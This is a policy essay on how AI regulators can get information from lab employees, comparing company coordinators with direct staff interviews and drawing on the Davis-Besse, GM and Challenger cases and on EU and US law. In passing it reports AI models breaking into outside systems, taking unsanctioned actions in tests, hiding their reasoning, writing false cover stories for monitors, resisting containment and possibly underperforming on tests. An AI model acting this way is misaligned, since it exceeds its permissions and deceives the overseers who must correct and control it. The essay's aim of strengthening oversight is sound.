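# Company Coordinators or Direct Staff Access: How AI Regulators Can Learn What Lab Employees Know

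## What regulators need from lab employees, and the routes by which they can get it

A government that wants to know whether an AI system is safe must get most of its information from the company that built it. AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, hold the test results, the records and the models, including some that nobody outside the labs has used. California built its law on advanced AI around this fact. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains that the state trusts the labs to design their own risk management and to disclose the evidence behind it, because they "hold much of the relevant technical expertise". Public bodies then verify what the labs claim.

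To verify, a regulator has to ask questions, and it has some choice about whom it asks. It can use a coordinated channel, sending every question to coordinators, the employees the company designates to receive questions and send back answers. They often work in legal or regulatory affairs. The regulator can also have direct staff access, which means that it talks to individual engineers and researchers itself and lets them make contact on their own. The company does not choose which employees take part, attend the conversations or edit what is said. Coordinators are useful because they know which of several thousand people ran a given test, can assemble an answer from multiple teams, and commit the company to that answer. But a regulator that relies on coordinators alone may never hear about dangers that people inside the lab already see.

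### What employees know that the paperwork lacks

Suppose a lab tests how well a new model can help someone make a biological weapon, and sends the regulator the score. The engineer who ran the test may know that the team used an earlier version of the model, that some of the answer keys were wrong, and that the model seemed to give up halfway through the harder tasks. None of this is secret, but nobody wrote it down because everyone on the team already knew it and had other work to do. Much of what matters about a test is working knowledge like this, which a regulator can't infer from the score alone.

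Safety reports leave out disagreement in a different way. Before a lab releases a model, its staff have usually argued about whether to do so. Someone with authority then decides, and the people who draft the safety report describe the decision and the reasons for it. The researcher who lost the argument may still disagree. There is nothing improper in this, since reopening every argument in every document would be impractical. But a regulator weighing the same decision would want to know that the argument happened and what evidence the losing side had.

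The person who writes a safety report can have doubts that don't fit in it. David Robinson led the writing of the reports behind 12 OpenAI launches and resigned in the autumn of 2026. In an essay for The Atlantic, he wrote that AI firms are not being "nearly careful enough" and that the sprint from launch to launch leaves too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He also argued that OpenAI's habit of releasing a system, looking for problems and then improving the guardrails "guarantees periodic failures", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns* (2026). OpenAI answered that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Neither account suggests that Robinson put anything false into the reports or left out a test result. He objected to pace and culture, which have no obvious place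 in a report on one model.

Regulators also need to hear employees' doubts about whether a test measures anything. The OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam said in September 2026 that models increasingly detect when someone is watching them, which makes their real behaviour harder to test (The New Voice of Ukraine, *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks*). Selsam spoke publicly, but a colleague with the same doubt about a specific test, run to a specific deadline, is much less likely to do so, even though that narrower doubt would be more useful to a regulator.

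Employees can be wrong. Most of them see only one part of a large project, and some have grievances. A regulator therefore needs leads from them that it can check. A lead worth having is called a material concern, which is an employee's belief about a risk that would change the regulator's decision or inquiry if the regulator knew of that belief.

### Four routes, in order of company control

| Route | Who chooses the speaker | Who hears the answer | Who can edit it |
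|---|---|---|---|
| Written answer from a coordinator | The company | The coordinator and any reviewers, then the regulator | Everyone who reviews the draft |
| Interview with staff the company picks | The company | The regulator, and usually a manager or company lawyer | The employee while speaking; the company, by preparing the employee beforehand or sending corrections later |
| Private interview with staff the regulator picks | The regulator | The regulator | The employee |
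| Staff-initiated report | The employee | The regulator | The employee |

A regulator that receives a written answer may not learn whose knowledge it is based on. The coordinator passes the question to a team, someone on the team drafts a reply, and other people revise it before the company sends it. This is slow, but it produces the most considered statement of the company's position, and the regulator can hold the company to it.

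Interviewing staff the company picks also lets the regulator ask follow-up questions, such as why a researcher hesitated over a question about a test. But the company will tend to send people who are articulate, senior and comfortable with the official account. It may have no cynical motive and simply choose the people who explain things best. Having a manager in the room further affects what employees say, because they are also speaking to someone who decides on promotions.

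In a private interview, the regulator chooses the employee, and no one from management or company counsel is present. The company may well know that the interview took place, but it doesn't hear what is said. Because the regulator makes the choice, it must know enough about the lab to choose well. Without a staff list or any knowledge of who works on what, it will choose badly and may be reassured by someone who had no contact with the problem.

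A staff-initiated report is information that an employee brings to a regulator without being asked and without the company's involvement. It may be confidential, meaning the regulator knows who made the report but does not tell the company, or anonymous, meaning the regulator does not know who made it. An employee who comes forward can raise something the regulator had never heard of, whereas private interviews depend on the regulator thinking of the right question. However, the regulator hears only from employees willing to come forward, so it cannot treat a lack of reports as evidence that there are no problems.

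Regulators can combine these routes freely. For example, a regulator might get a written answer on Monday and ask three engineers about it on Thursday. A lab can also host embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the lab with access much like an employee's and can use several of the routes at once.

### When a channel hides a concern

People who distrust coordinated channels often say that they "hide" things, and people who run them take offence. It helps to fix a meaning. A channel hides a concern when three conditions hold together:

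1. At least one employee holds a material concern.
2. The regulator has asked a question that covers it.
3. The answer omits it.

The second condition keeps the company from being blamed unfairly. If the regulator never asked about the biological-weapons test, the engineer's doubts about it are missing from the answers because of a gap in the questions. The wording of the questions also matters. If the regulator asks "What is the company's assessment of the test?", it is requesting an official view, and a coordinator who leaves out one engineer's dissent has answered properly. A regulator who wants to know what individuals think has to ask for that, with a question such as "Does anyone who worked on the test doubt the result?"

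The first condition depends on the word "material". Without it, the condition would be too easy to meet, because somebody in a company of several thousand people will believe almost anything, and every channel would hide something every week. A concern is material if it would change what the regulator does next, which excludes vague unease about the future of AI. An engineer's belief that the team tested the wrong version of the model would be material even if it were mistaken, because the regulator would check it. A regulator can judge whether a concern is material only after hearing it, so nobody can count hidden concerns from the answers alone.

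The definition intentionally leaves out motive. Deliberate concealment happens when someone knows of the concern, sees that the question covers it, and leaves it out so that the regulator will not learn of it. Loss without intent covers every other case. The team lead who gets the coordinator's email may never have heard the engineer's doubts, may have heard them in March and forgotten, or may think the matter closed. Some cases are near the border. A coordinator who reads a question narrowly in good faith has lost the concern without intent, but one who avoids asking the engineers so as to have nothing to report is much closer to concealing it.

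A regulator with only one channel will struggle to tell whether a concern was concealed or lost by accident, because the reply can seem fluent and complete either way. The two problems need different remedies. Asking more people better questions can recover a concern that was lost by accident. But if the coordinator is suppressing it, better questions sent through the same coordinator will probably fail too, and the regulator needs another way to reach employees, and perhaps a penalty.

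### Which public bodies deal with AI labs

Some of the public bodies that deal with labs are regulators, which can enforce rules against a company. Others only test models.

The clearest example of such a regulator is the EU AI Office, part of the European Commission. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Office has been able to evaluate models, restrict market access and impose fines. On 24 August it sent model providers its first formal requests for information, which companies answer in writing, and it has also launched a whistleblower tool through which staff can report on their own initiative, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarises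 Euronews's reporting, describes two incidents: an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The Office judged the documents that the two companies had volunteered insufficient and sent them requests, according to the same account.

In the United States, the states have done most of the legislating. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and Illinois's SB 315 follows in 2027 (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). In New York, an office in the Department of Financial Services registers large developers and will oversee their incident reports, while a new unit under the Attorney General will enforce the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). Recommendations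 released by the California governor's office on 18 November 2026, which are not yet law, would have the state set baseline standards itself and make independent oversight mandatory (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). At the federal level, the Federal Trade Commission, a general consumer-protection and competition regulator, is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI safety, Walker (2026) reported in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*.

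The UK AI Security Institute tests models and records what they do. In one set of cybersecurity tests, its staff documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Its American counterpart, until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also tests models, which labs submit voluntarily. Now renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, it has $10 million a year and no permanent head, and it has recently not been publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). The White House finalised a framework for such testing in August but had not released it when CBS News reported on it in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders could not tell whether it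 provides for talking to staff. A testing body can ask to speak to a lab's researchers, but the lab can refuse.

### The Axios report of 24 November 2026

In late November, Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. The sources said that many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their most powerful internal models. In internal tests, they said, the models had become difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control. Some had hidden their reasoning or written a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models inside the companies and whether to train new ones at all, though some thought the problem fixable. Employees with direct knowledge said they feared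 that executives would put profit ahead of safety, and several thought those executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company's responsibility begins in training, and that it "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us". The spokesperson also cited a recent model whose initial training Anthropic had delayed for more security work. In the replies Mills printed, neither company disputed that employees hold these doubts.

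The report is good evidence that serious doubts exist inside both labs, but weak evidence of how common they are, because "many" gives no number and people "familiar with the internal debates" may not be employees. In August Axios had also quoted a source on "a lot of real concern internally" among researchers, and in September Fortune (2026), covering a resignation from Anthropic, reported the claim that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If that claim is right, the senior people a company sends to meet a regulator may be concerned themselves, though they may not say so in front of a company lawyer.

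Some of the doubts were also public. Anthropic's alignment lead had written on X in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". A regulator could learn about the general worry from social media, but to act it would need to know which model had escaped control, in which test, and who had objected to what, and it could not learn those details there.

These views reached the public through a reporter. The next day, as Mills (2026) recounted in *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter*, leading Democrats were calling for new restrictions on AI. They were relying on sources they could not question. The Axios report does not establish what regulators already knew. Staff at both labs clearly had concerns, some of which would matter to almost any regulator. The EU AI Office had asked both companies about security and external evaluation, which might cover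 the containment problems, although lawyers dispute whether the AI Act applies to the summer's incidents. But the companies' answers are not public, and they may have described all of these concerns in full or none of them. Until someone compares the answers with what staff believed, the charge that a coordinated channel hid the concerns remains unproven.

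## Running a company response channel, and where concerns drop out of it

When David Robinson left OpenAI, he called for AI companies to adopt safeguards like those of nuclear plants, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). Nuclear operators answer their regulator under strict rules. In 2001 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could demand written answers under oath, and everything an operator submitted had to be "complete and accurate in all material respects". Operators also used coordinators. One coordinated reply that year, from the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, led to a criminal case in which prosecutors reconstructed the reply draft by draft. The appeals court's opinion, attached to an NRC (2010) filing, gives an unusually full record for a coordinated channel of who wrote what, who objected and who signed.

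### Why companies coordinate

A signed letter commits the company in a way that phone estimates from four engineers would not. Prosecutors could charge Davis-Besse staff over particular sentences because those sentences appeared in numbered letters with named approvers.

Written answers can also be more accurate than spoken ones. On a conference call in October 2001, David Geisen, the plant's manager of design engineering, wrongly told NRC staff that the company had inspected 100 percent of the reactor's lid. Two weeks later the company sent a nozzle-by-nozzle table with lower figures. The table was also wrong, but by less, because somebody had to review the inspection videos to fill it in.

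An AI lab has further reasons to coordinate. A full answer about security might describe how the lab guards its models, and an engineer on the phone may not realise that a seemingly harmless detail is the one a thief or competitor still needs. Several authorities may ask similar questions in the same month, and if nobody keeps track, researchers will answer each one afresh and give inconsistent answers. Labs that host embedded evaluators need liaisons for much the same reason. And if an engineer guesses "probably fine" in conversation, the regulator may record it as the company's position.

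These are good reasons, and a regulator that abolished the channel would soon want it back.

### One question, from receipt to reply

The cooling water at Davis-Besse contains boric acid, which can leak through cracked nozzles in the reactor vessel's lid (the "head") and corrode the steel. Several similar plants had found cracked nozzles by August 2001, when the NRC wrote to the operators of all 69 US reactors of this general type, according to the Department of Justice. The NRC gave them thirty days to describe their recent inspections of the head, including "any limitations" on seeing the bare metal. High-risk plants, including Davis-Besse, also had to inspect by the end of the year or justify waiting. The operator, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait for a refuelling stop in April 2002 because an early shutdown was expensive. So everyone who handled the question knew which answer the company would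 prefer, as staff at an AI lab presumably would a few weeks before a launch.

FirstEnergy hired a contractor, Rodney Cook, to coordinate the reply. Someone in such a process has to decide what the question covers, and a concern can drop out at that step. FirstEnergy's reply described the scope of its inspections as the bare metal "area that was accessible through the weep holes", the small openings through which technicians pushed a camera. This definition excluded whatever the camera couldn't reach, so no inspection could fall short.

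General Motors gave similarly narrow answers when the US road-safety regulator asked what had caused fatal crashes in cars with a faulty ignition switch. In at least three cases GM replied that it had not assessed the cause, although it had known for years that those models could suddenly lose power, according to ABI's summary of reporting by The New York Times. That answer may have been literally correct if "assess" means reaching a formal finding. Information can also be lost earlier, when staff label a problem. The lawyer Anton Valukas's investigation, covered in MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014), found that the stalling got less attention once GM staff had classed it as an annoyance. Likewise, a lab coordinator who asks a team for its "safety incidents" will miss whatever the team filed as bugs.

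The company then chooses whom to ask. At Davis-Besse, Andrew Siemaszko was asked to write the first draft. He was the obvious choice because he was the engineer who had run the latest inspection and cleaning, in 2000, but this also meant he was describing his own work. Geisen later told him to add the 1996 inspection to the table, though Siemaszko had not seen the head that year and had to rely on others. His colleague Prasoon Goyal, who directed the 1996 inspection, had written at the time that he could see an estimated 50 or 60 percent of the head. FirstEnergy told the NRC that the 1996 team had inspected all of it.

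Goyal also reviewed the first letter. Siemaszko's draft claimed that the 2000 team had inspected 95 percent of the nozzles. Goyal questioned this because so much boric acid had been visible on top of the head. Siemaszko changed the figure to "majority". Cook asked what "majority" meant, and Siemaszko answered 90 percent. Goyal raised concerns again. Each man did something that careful drafting calls for, but together they turned a doubt about whether anyone could see the nozzles into an argument over a percentage. In the final letter, FirstEnergy told the NRC that the narrow gap above the head "does not impede visual inspection". A prosecution expert who later reviewed the videos found that 23 of the 69 nozzles were visible in 2000, and only 5 were visible well enough to meet the NRC's standard.

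The court's opinion has little on legal review, but GM's replies show how it can limit what a company discloses. In one fatal case, while the victim's family was suing the company, GM wrote that attorney-client privilege, which keeps a client's communications with its lawyers confidential, may have prevented it from disclosing anything, according to Bend Bulletin's *Documents show GM as evasive* (2014). In other cases it wrote only "GM opts not to respond", as ABI noted. A lawyer defending a lawsuit has good reason to keep an engineer's speculation about the cause out of a government file, but that speculation may be right, and the regulator never sees it. At an AI lab, lawyers would probably cut less. An employee might write "the model may have been holding back on this test, though we can't show it", and a lawyer might strike the sentence because the company can't support it.

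Executives then approve the letter. Each Davis-Besse letter had a "green sheet" listing the people who had contributed to it or reviewed it, with space for each to sign and date. Geisen signed the first one for himself and for his boss. Goyal testified that he was uncomfortable signing because the letter misrepresented how thorough the inspections had been. He signed anyway, and the sheet didn't distinguish his signature from those of people who agreed with the letter.

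After the first letter, the NRC kept asking questions until late November. FirstEnergy sent photographs that Siemaszko had selected and Geisen had captioned as "representative", but they left out the larger deposits. Geisen then played excerpts of the inspection videos for NRC staff, controlling the playback himself. Allen Hiser of the NRC testified that Geisen skipped segments showing heavy deposits and declined to show the 2000 tape because he said it was "even worse". Hiser also said he had no idea whether Geisen skipped the segments on purpose, and Geisen testified that he had shown the whole 1996 tape. A few days later, Siemaszko met NRC staff and assured them that the inspections had been sufficient. The regulator did therefore talk to an engineer, but the company had picked Siemaszko, who had written the first draft, rather than Goyal, who had doubts about it.

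The NRC relied on the letters and let the plant run until February 2002. During the inspection that followed, FirstEnergy found a cavity the size of a football in the reactor head. Acid had eaten through the carbon steel, leaving only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick.

Goyal's doubt meets all three conditions for a hidden concern. He held it, the NRC had asked about limits on the view during inspections, and the answer omitted it. Goyal partly agreed with the company, though. In June 2001 he had drafted a memorandum concluding that the plant could put off inspecting the nozzles until the refuelling stop. He doubted how much the earlier inspections had covered, and FirstEnergy's whole calculation that waiting was safe depended on that coverage.

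Whether anyone meant to deceive the NRC is harder to say. A jury convicted Geisen on three counts and acquitted Cook, the coordinator. But later NRC records show that the agency's own licensing board set aside its enforcement order against Geisen, and that the commissioners affirmed that decision in August 2010. Two tribunals with access to emails and sworn testimony reached different conclusions about Geisen, so an official reading the letters in October 2001 could not have settled the question.

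### Repairing the channel without closing it

| Where the concern drops out | What the regulator sees | What the regulator can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Someone reads the question narrowly | A direct answer to a slightly different question | The company's restatement of the question, with a list of what it treated as out of scope |
| Nobody asks the doubter | A confident answer with no names on it | The names of contributors, and of people who did the work but did not contribute |
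| Drafters merge dissent into a consensus | One figure, with no range and no disagreement | A statement of dissent in the dissenter's own words |
| A lawyer cuts a caveat or claims privilege | A clean, short answer, or a refusal | A log of what the company withheld and why |
| Executives approve without checking | A senior signature | A signed certificate of completeness that records what the signer checked |

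Davis-Besse already had some of these safeguards (named contributors, an oath and a legal duty of completeness), but Goyal's doubt still did not reach the NRC in time. They helped mostly afterwards, when investigators needed to know whom to question. That has some value as a deterrent, but the grand jury's indictment came in January 2006, more than four years after the letters.

The green sheet had no place to record disagreement. A regulator could require the company to ask every contributor, "Do you disagree with anything material in this answer, or think that it leaves something out?", and to attach the replies unedited. This would take very little work. It would also protect the contributors. FirstEnergy fired Goyal and Siemaszko in 2002 for their roles in the misleading letters, and a written objection would have served Goyal better than keeping his discomfort to himself. But contributors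 who are afraid of their managers will write "no", and a company that picks the contributors can pick contented ones.

The value of a certificate of completeness depends on the work done before it is signed. In the Geisen case, the judges upheld an instruction that let jurors convict someone who had deliberately avoided learning the truth. The trial judge had also told jurors that carelessness, negligence or foolishness was not enough. Requiring only a signature therefore discourages a coordinator from deliberately not asking the engineers, but does much less to prevent one from forgetting to ask. If the certificate must also list the people consulted and the records searched, the regulator can see who or what was left out.

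The company can also check its own replies. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues that AI developers should have an audit team that examines risk management, is independent of senior management and reports to the board of directors. He also suggests that whistleblowers could go to this team. Such a team could also check one in ten replies to the regulator by asking the people who did the work what the reply left out. Schuett concedes that auditing adds friction and that senior management can capture internal auditors, so a regulator should want to see the results of those checks, not just hear that they exist.

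### An invented example: forty people, five doubters

Suppose, purely for illustration, that 40 people work on an AI system and 5 of them hold the same material concern. A regulator sends a question that covers it. The coordinator consults 3 of the 40, chosen at random. The chance that none of the 5 is among them is

(35/40) × (34/39) × (33/38) ≈ 0.66

The coordinator therefore hears the concern about 34% of the time. The draft then goes through three reviews, by a team lead, a lawyer and an executive. Each reviewer leaves the concern in 80% of the time, so it survives all three about 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The regulator therefore hears the concern only about 17% of the time (0.34 × 0.51), even though nobody in the example has lied.

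The numbers are made up, and 17% is not an estimate for any real lab. It is more useful to change the assumptions and see what happens:

| Assumption changed | Chance that the regulator hears the concern |
|---|---|
| None | 17% |
| Only 1 of the 40 holds the concern | 4% |
| The three reviewers always agree with one another | 27% |
| Each review preserves the concern with probability 0.95 | 29% |
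| Nobody reviews the draft | 34% |
| The coordinator consults 10 people at random | 40% |
| All 5 doubters belong to the 8-person team that ran the test, and the coordinator picks 3 of those 8 | 50% |
| The coordinator consults all 40 | 51% |

The least realistic assumption is that the coordinator chooses experts at random, and it strongly affects the result. A coordinator who knows which team ran the test can do almost as well by asking three people as by asking everybody, which is a point in favour of good coordinators. But one who asks three managers, none of whom shares the doubt, will never hear the concern. Even consulting everybody can't raise the figure above 51% while the three reviews stay as they are. A regulator that improves only the choice of experts, or only the editing, leaves at least half of the problem in place.

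The example also assumes that a doubter always speaks up when the coordinator asks. Some won't, and then every figure in the table is too high.

### The Challenger launch decision

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of its booster rockets, and one of those joints had failed. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had argued against launching. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* follows their warning almost hour by hour, largely through the testimony of the people involved.

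The forecast for launch time was about 26°F. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F, and on that flight hot gas had blown past a seal and left black soot. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, argued on a conference call with NASA that cold would harden the rubber and make it slower to seal the joint. His evidence was weakened by a flight launched at 75°F, on which gas had also got past a seal, though it had left less soot. NASA staff asked him to quantify the risk, and he said he couldn't. Thiokol's vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, nevertheless presented the engineers' recommendation not to launch below 53°F. Joe Kilminster, who ran the booster programme at Thiokol, backed him.

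The NASA managers on the call came from the Marshall Space Flight Center, which oversaw the boosters. One of them, George Hardy, said he was "appalled" but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Another, Lawrence Mulloy, disputed the reasoning at length. Kilminster asked for five minutes off the line, and Thiokol took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson went through the sketches and photographs again until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior vice president, Jerald Mason, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers made the decision among themselves. Lund later testified that they normally had to show the booster was ready to fly, but this time they had tried to prove it would not work and couldn't.

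When the call resumed, Kilminster read out a new recommendation to launch. Thiokol's managers now reasoned that the main O-ring could withstand three times the worst erosion seen so far, and that a second ring would seal if the first did not. Stanley Reinartz of Marshall asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Boisjoly later said he had already made his case and saw no point in going further. NASA asked for the recommendation in writing, and Thiokol faxed it, signed only by Kilminster.

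William Lucas, the director of Marshall, saw the fax with Thiokol's coordinated reply at about five in the morning, after Mulloy and Reinartz had told him that Thiokol had raised a concern and resolved it. He knew that some people at Thiokol had first recommended against launching below 53°F, but he told the commission that he would have objected if he had known that nearly all the engineers opposed the flight. Thiokol's objections did not reach the officials above Marshall. Mulloy spoke that night to Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager, about the ships waiting to recover the boosters, but did not mention the O-rings because he thought they were a matter for his own level. Aldrich and the launch director testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections, as did Jesse Moore, the NASA official in charge of space flight.

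Part of the problem began long before that night. Marshall's booster office did not class O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so it never entered the anomaly log sent to Aldrich's office. GM's "annoyance" label had the same effect. The Rogers Commission found that as the joint problems multiplied, NASA played them down in briefings to management.

The Rogers Commission called the decision to launch flawed and judged it highly unlikely that the officials who made it would have gone ahead had they known all the facts. It criticised Marshall for trying to contain serious problems instead of reporting them upward. It concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves at Marshall's urging, against the views of their engineers, "in order to accommodate a major customer". Mulloy denied that NASA had told Thiokol to reconsider, but Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior man at the launch site, testified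 that NASA had directed a reassessment because it found the first recommendation unacceptable.

NASA was Thiokol's customer and wanted to fly, so Thiokol was under pressure to drop a warning that NASA did not want to hear. A regulator would normally want the warning. A lab's motive for dropping one would be to win approval or avoid a delay, so FirstEnergy is a closer match, as is Boeing in its dealings with the US aviation regulator. Challenger is also not a clean case of a company channel hiding a concern, because Thiokol's engineers spoke directly to Marshall's managers and showed them their own charts. The managers argued with them and then told their own superiors very little. A regulator's staff can likewise hear a concern and fail to pass it on. Reinartz's question also failed because he put it to a conference line on which the engineers' own bosses had just announced the decision,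 a problem that bears on any request for dissent.

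## Checking what AI law lets a regulator ask of companies and staff

A regulator who wants to ask an engineer about dissent without the engineer's bosses listening first has to check whether the law allows it. That depends on where the engineer works and, in the EU, on whether the questions are about a model or a product that runs on it. The table shows the law as of early December 2026.

| Law and status | Can the authority demand documents? | Can it interview employees it names? | Can it exclude the company? | Can staff report to an authority? | Whom does the law protect? |
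|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models (enforceable since 2 August 2026) | Yes | No | No | Yes, through the AI Office's tool | People whose work relationship falls under EU law |
| EU AI Act, certain AI systems (new powers since summer 2026) | Yes | Yes, during an inspection | Unsettled | Yes, through the same tool | The same people |
| EU competition law, for comparison | Yes | Yes, during an inspection | No, and the company gets the recording | Yes | The same people |
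| California SB 53 (since 1 January 2026) | Mostly fixed filings | No | No | Yes, to the Attorney General or a federal authority | Employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents |
| New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Mostly fixed filings | No | No | Only under general labour law | Left to general labour law |
| Illinois SB 315 (from 1 January 2027, audits from 2028) | Mostly fixed filings, plus a yearly audit | None reported | None reported | Confidential channels, partly inside the company | Employees who raise AI safety concerns |
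| S. 1792, a bill in the US Senate | No | No | No | Yes, to federal agencies or Congress | Employees and contractors, including former ones |

None of the AI laws gives a regulator a clear right to interview a lab employee in private, which US workplace-safety inspectors have had since 1970. Older general laws provide some alternatives. State attorneys general can usually subpoena documents and testimony when they suspect a breach, and the Federal Trade Commission can order individuals to testify. But a witness can bring a lawyer, possibly one paid by the company, and a subpoena is a burdensome way to find out which version of a model somebody tested.

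### What the EU can demand from a lab

The AI Act treats general-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, separately from the products that run on them. For models, the European Commission can start by asking the provider for the documentation that the Act requires and "any additional information" it needs to assess compliance, according to its online text of *Article 91*. People with legal authority to represent the company must answer. Its lawyers can answer for them, but the company stays fully responsible if the reply is wrong or incomplete. The coordinated channel is therefore part of the law's design and not just a company habit.

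Until August the AI Office could engage with labs only informally, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. The Commission can now fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Office can still use this channel to learn a good deal about what individuals think. "Any additional information" seems broad enough to cover the names of the people who ran a test, or a statement from each of them on whether they doubt the result, as long as the Office can connect the request to a duty in the Act. That should be easy for the most capable models, because Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate them to a proper standard. A lab that leaves a doubt it knows about out of its response has supplied incomplete information and risks a fine. But the Office would first have to discover the omission, which it probably won't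 do without another route to staff.

Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the Office can also test the model itself when a provider's information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks from the most capable models. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, lets the Commission require access for these tests to source code, to the model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine how the model behaves) and to the infrastructure it runs on, up to "all levels of access granted to employees". The Commission can also make the lab switch off logging that would show what the evaluators looked at.

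These are strong powers. If a lab had checked whether its model could help with biological weapons but tested the wrong version, evaluators with this access could rerun the test on the right version without the lab learning which results interested them. But they would need a reason to pick that test out of dozens, and the regulation gives them no right to question the engineer who could provide one. The regulation lists the investigative steps that restart the time limit for imposing a fine: requests for information, requests for access, invitations to a structured dialogue and the opening of proceedings. The list isn't exhaustive and doesn't mention interviews, but it is a fair guide to the kind of investigation the drafters had in mind.

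A structured dialogue is the closest thing to a conversation. The Office can use it to invite the provider to explain its internal testing and safeguards before asking for access. The Office can ask the provider to bring the engineer who ran the test, but the provider can send someone else.

### What labs promise under the Code of Practice

Labs that sign the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) agree to keep records and submit documents, but not to interviews. They give the AI Office an unredacted copy of their safety framework within five business days of confirming it. They report serious incidents by deadlines that range from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen days for some other harms. They also record "key decisions" in their risk management so that they can show the Office how they reached them.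 These records might show that someone argued against a release, if the lab chose to write that down.

The Code deals with staff mainly in Measure 8.3, under which signatories promise to promote a "healthy risk culture". In the Code's examples of such a culture, staff can challenge decisions about risk, the company reminds workers of its whistleblower policy every year, and it does not retaliate against people who give authorities information about systemic risks that they reasonably believe to be true. These are only examples of indicators, so punishing a whistleblower would be evidence of a poor risk culture but would not clearly break a specific promise.

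Another of the Code's indicators is anonymous surveys which find that staff are comfortable raising concerns and know how to do it. The Office could probably use an ordinary Article 91 request to get a lab's latest survey results, including written comments. The coordinator would then forward staff views without having drafted them. But the lab would still have written the questions, and a survey about whether staff feel comfortable raising concerns is no substitute for one about whether they think the model is safe.

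### Questioning staff during an inspection

EU officials can question staff when they inspect certain AI systems, meaning finished products. They gained this power through amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the AI Office alone now supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, which would normally include a lab's chatbot. It also supervises AI systems within the largest online platforms and search engines. Under the new *Article 75a*, also published by the Institute, officials on an inspection can ask staff for oral or written explanations and record the answers. *Article 75c* lets the Office impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover until the company provides correct and complete answers.

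Officials can only ask questions that relate to the subject of the inspection, which they have to disclose to the company. The Act's most demanding rules for AI systems, on high-risk uses, do not apply until December 2027 or August 2028, according to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*. For now, an inspection of a chatbot would mostly concern banned practices and the duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI. An official inspecting labelling could not easily ask whether the underlying model had hidden its reasoning in a test.

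The right of entry covers only premises in the EU, while OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco. Article 75a also allows remote inspections, but it is unclear whether officials could use one to question a researcher in California by video, or whether they could ask a manager to leave the room.

Competition inspectors in the EU have a similar power, described in the European Commission's *Explanatory note on Commission inspections* (2024). When they search a company they suspect of fixing prices, for instance, they can ask any member of staff to explain facts or documents. The company can call its outside lawyers, but the inspectors have to accept only a short delay and can lawfully carry on without them. A company that refuses to explain, or misleads the inspectors, risks a fine, as Chambers' *Cartels 2025* (2025) notes.

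Afterwards the company receives a copy of any recording. If the employee had no authority to speak for the company, the Commission sets a deadline for the company's corrections and adds them to the employee's original answer. AI regulators should copy this rule. At Davis-Besse, other people's drafts left out Prasoon Goyal's doubts. Under the competition procedure, an official would have had both Goyal's words and FirstEnergy's corrections, and could have asked why they differed. But because the company gets the recording, the inspectors can't offer privacy to the people they choose to question, and an employee who is afraid of her manager will be careful about what she says.

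A separate clause in the EU's Digital Markets Act, which covers the largest online platforms, lets the Commission interview anyone who consents and record the interview, as Prighter's copy of *Chapter 5* shows. The AI Act's provisions on models have no equivalent. This does not forbid an official from talking to a willing researcher, but the researcher might reasonably ask what status the conversation has and whether it breaches her contract. A modest amendment adding a consent-based interview clause would answer at least the first question.

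### Reporting to the AI Office, with and without protection

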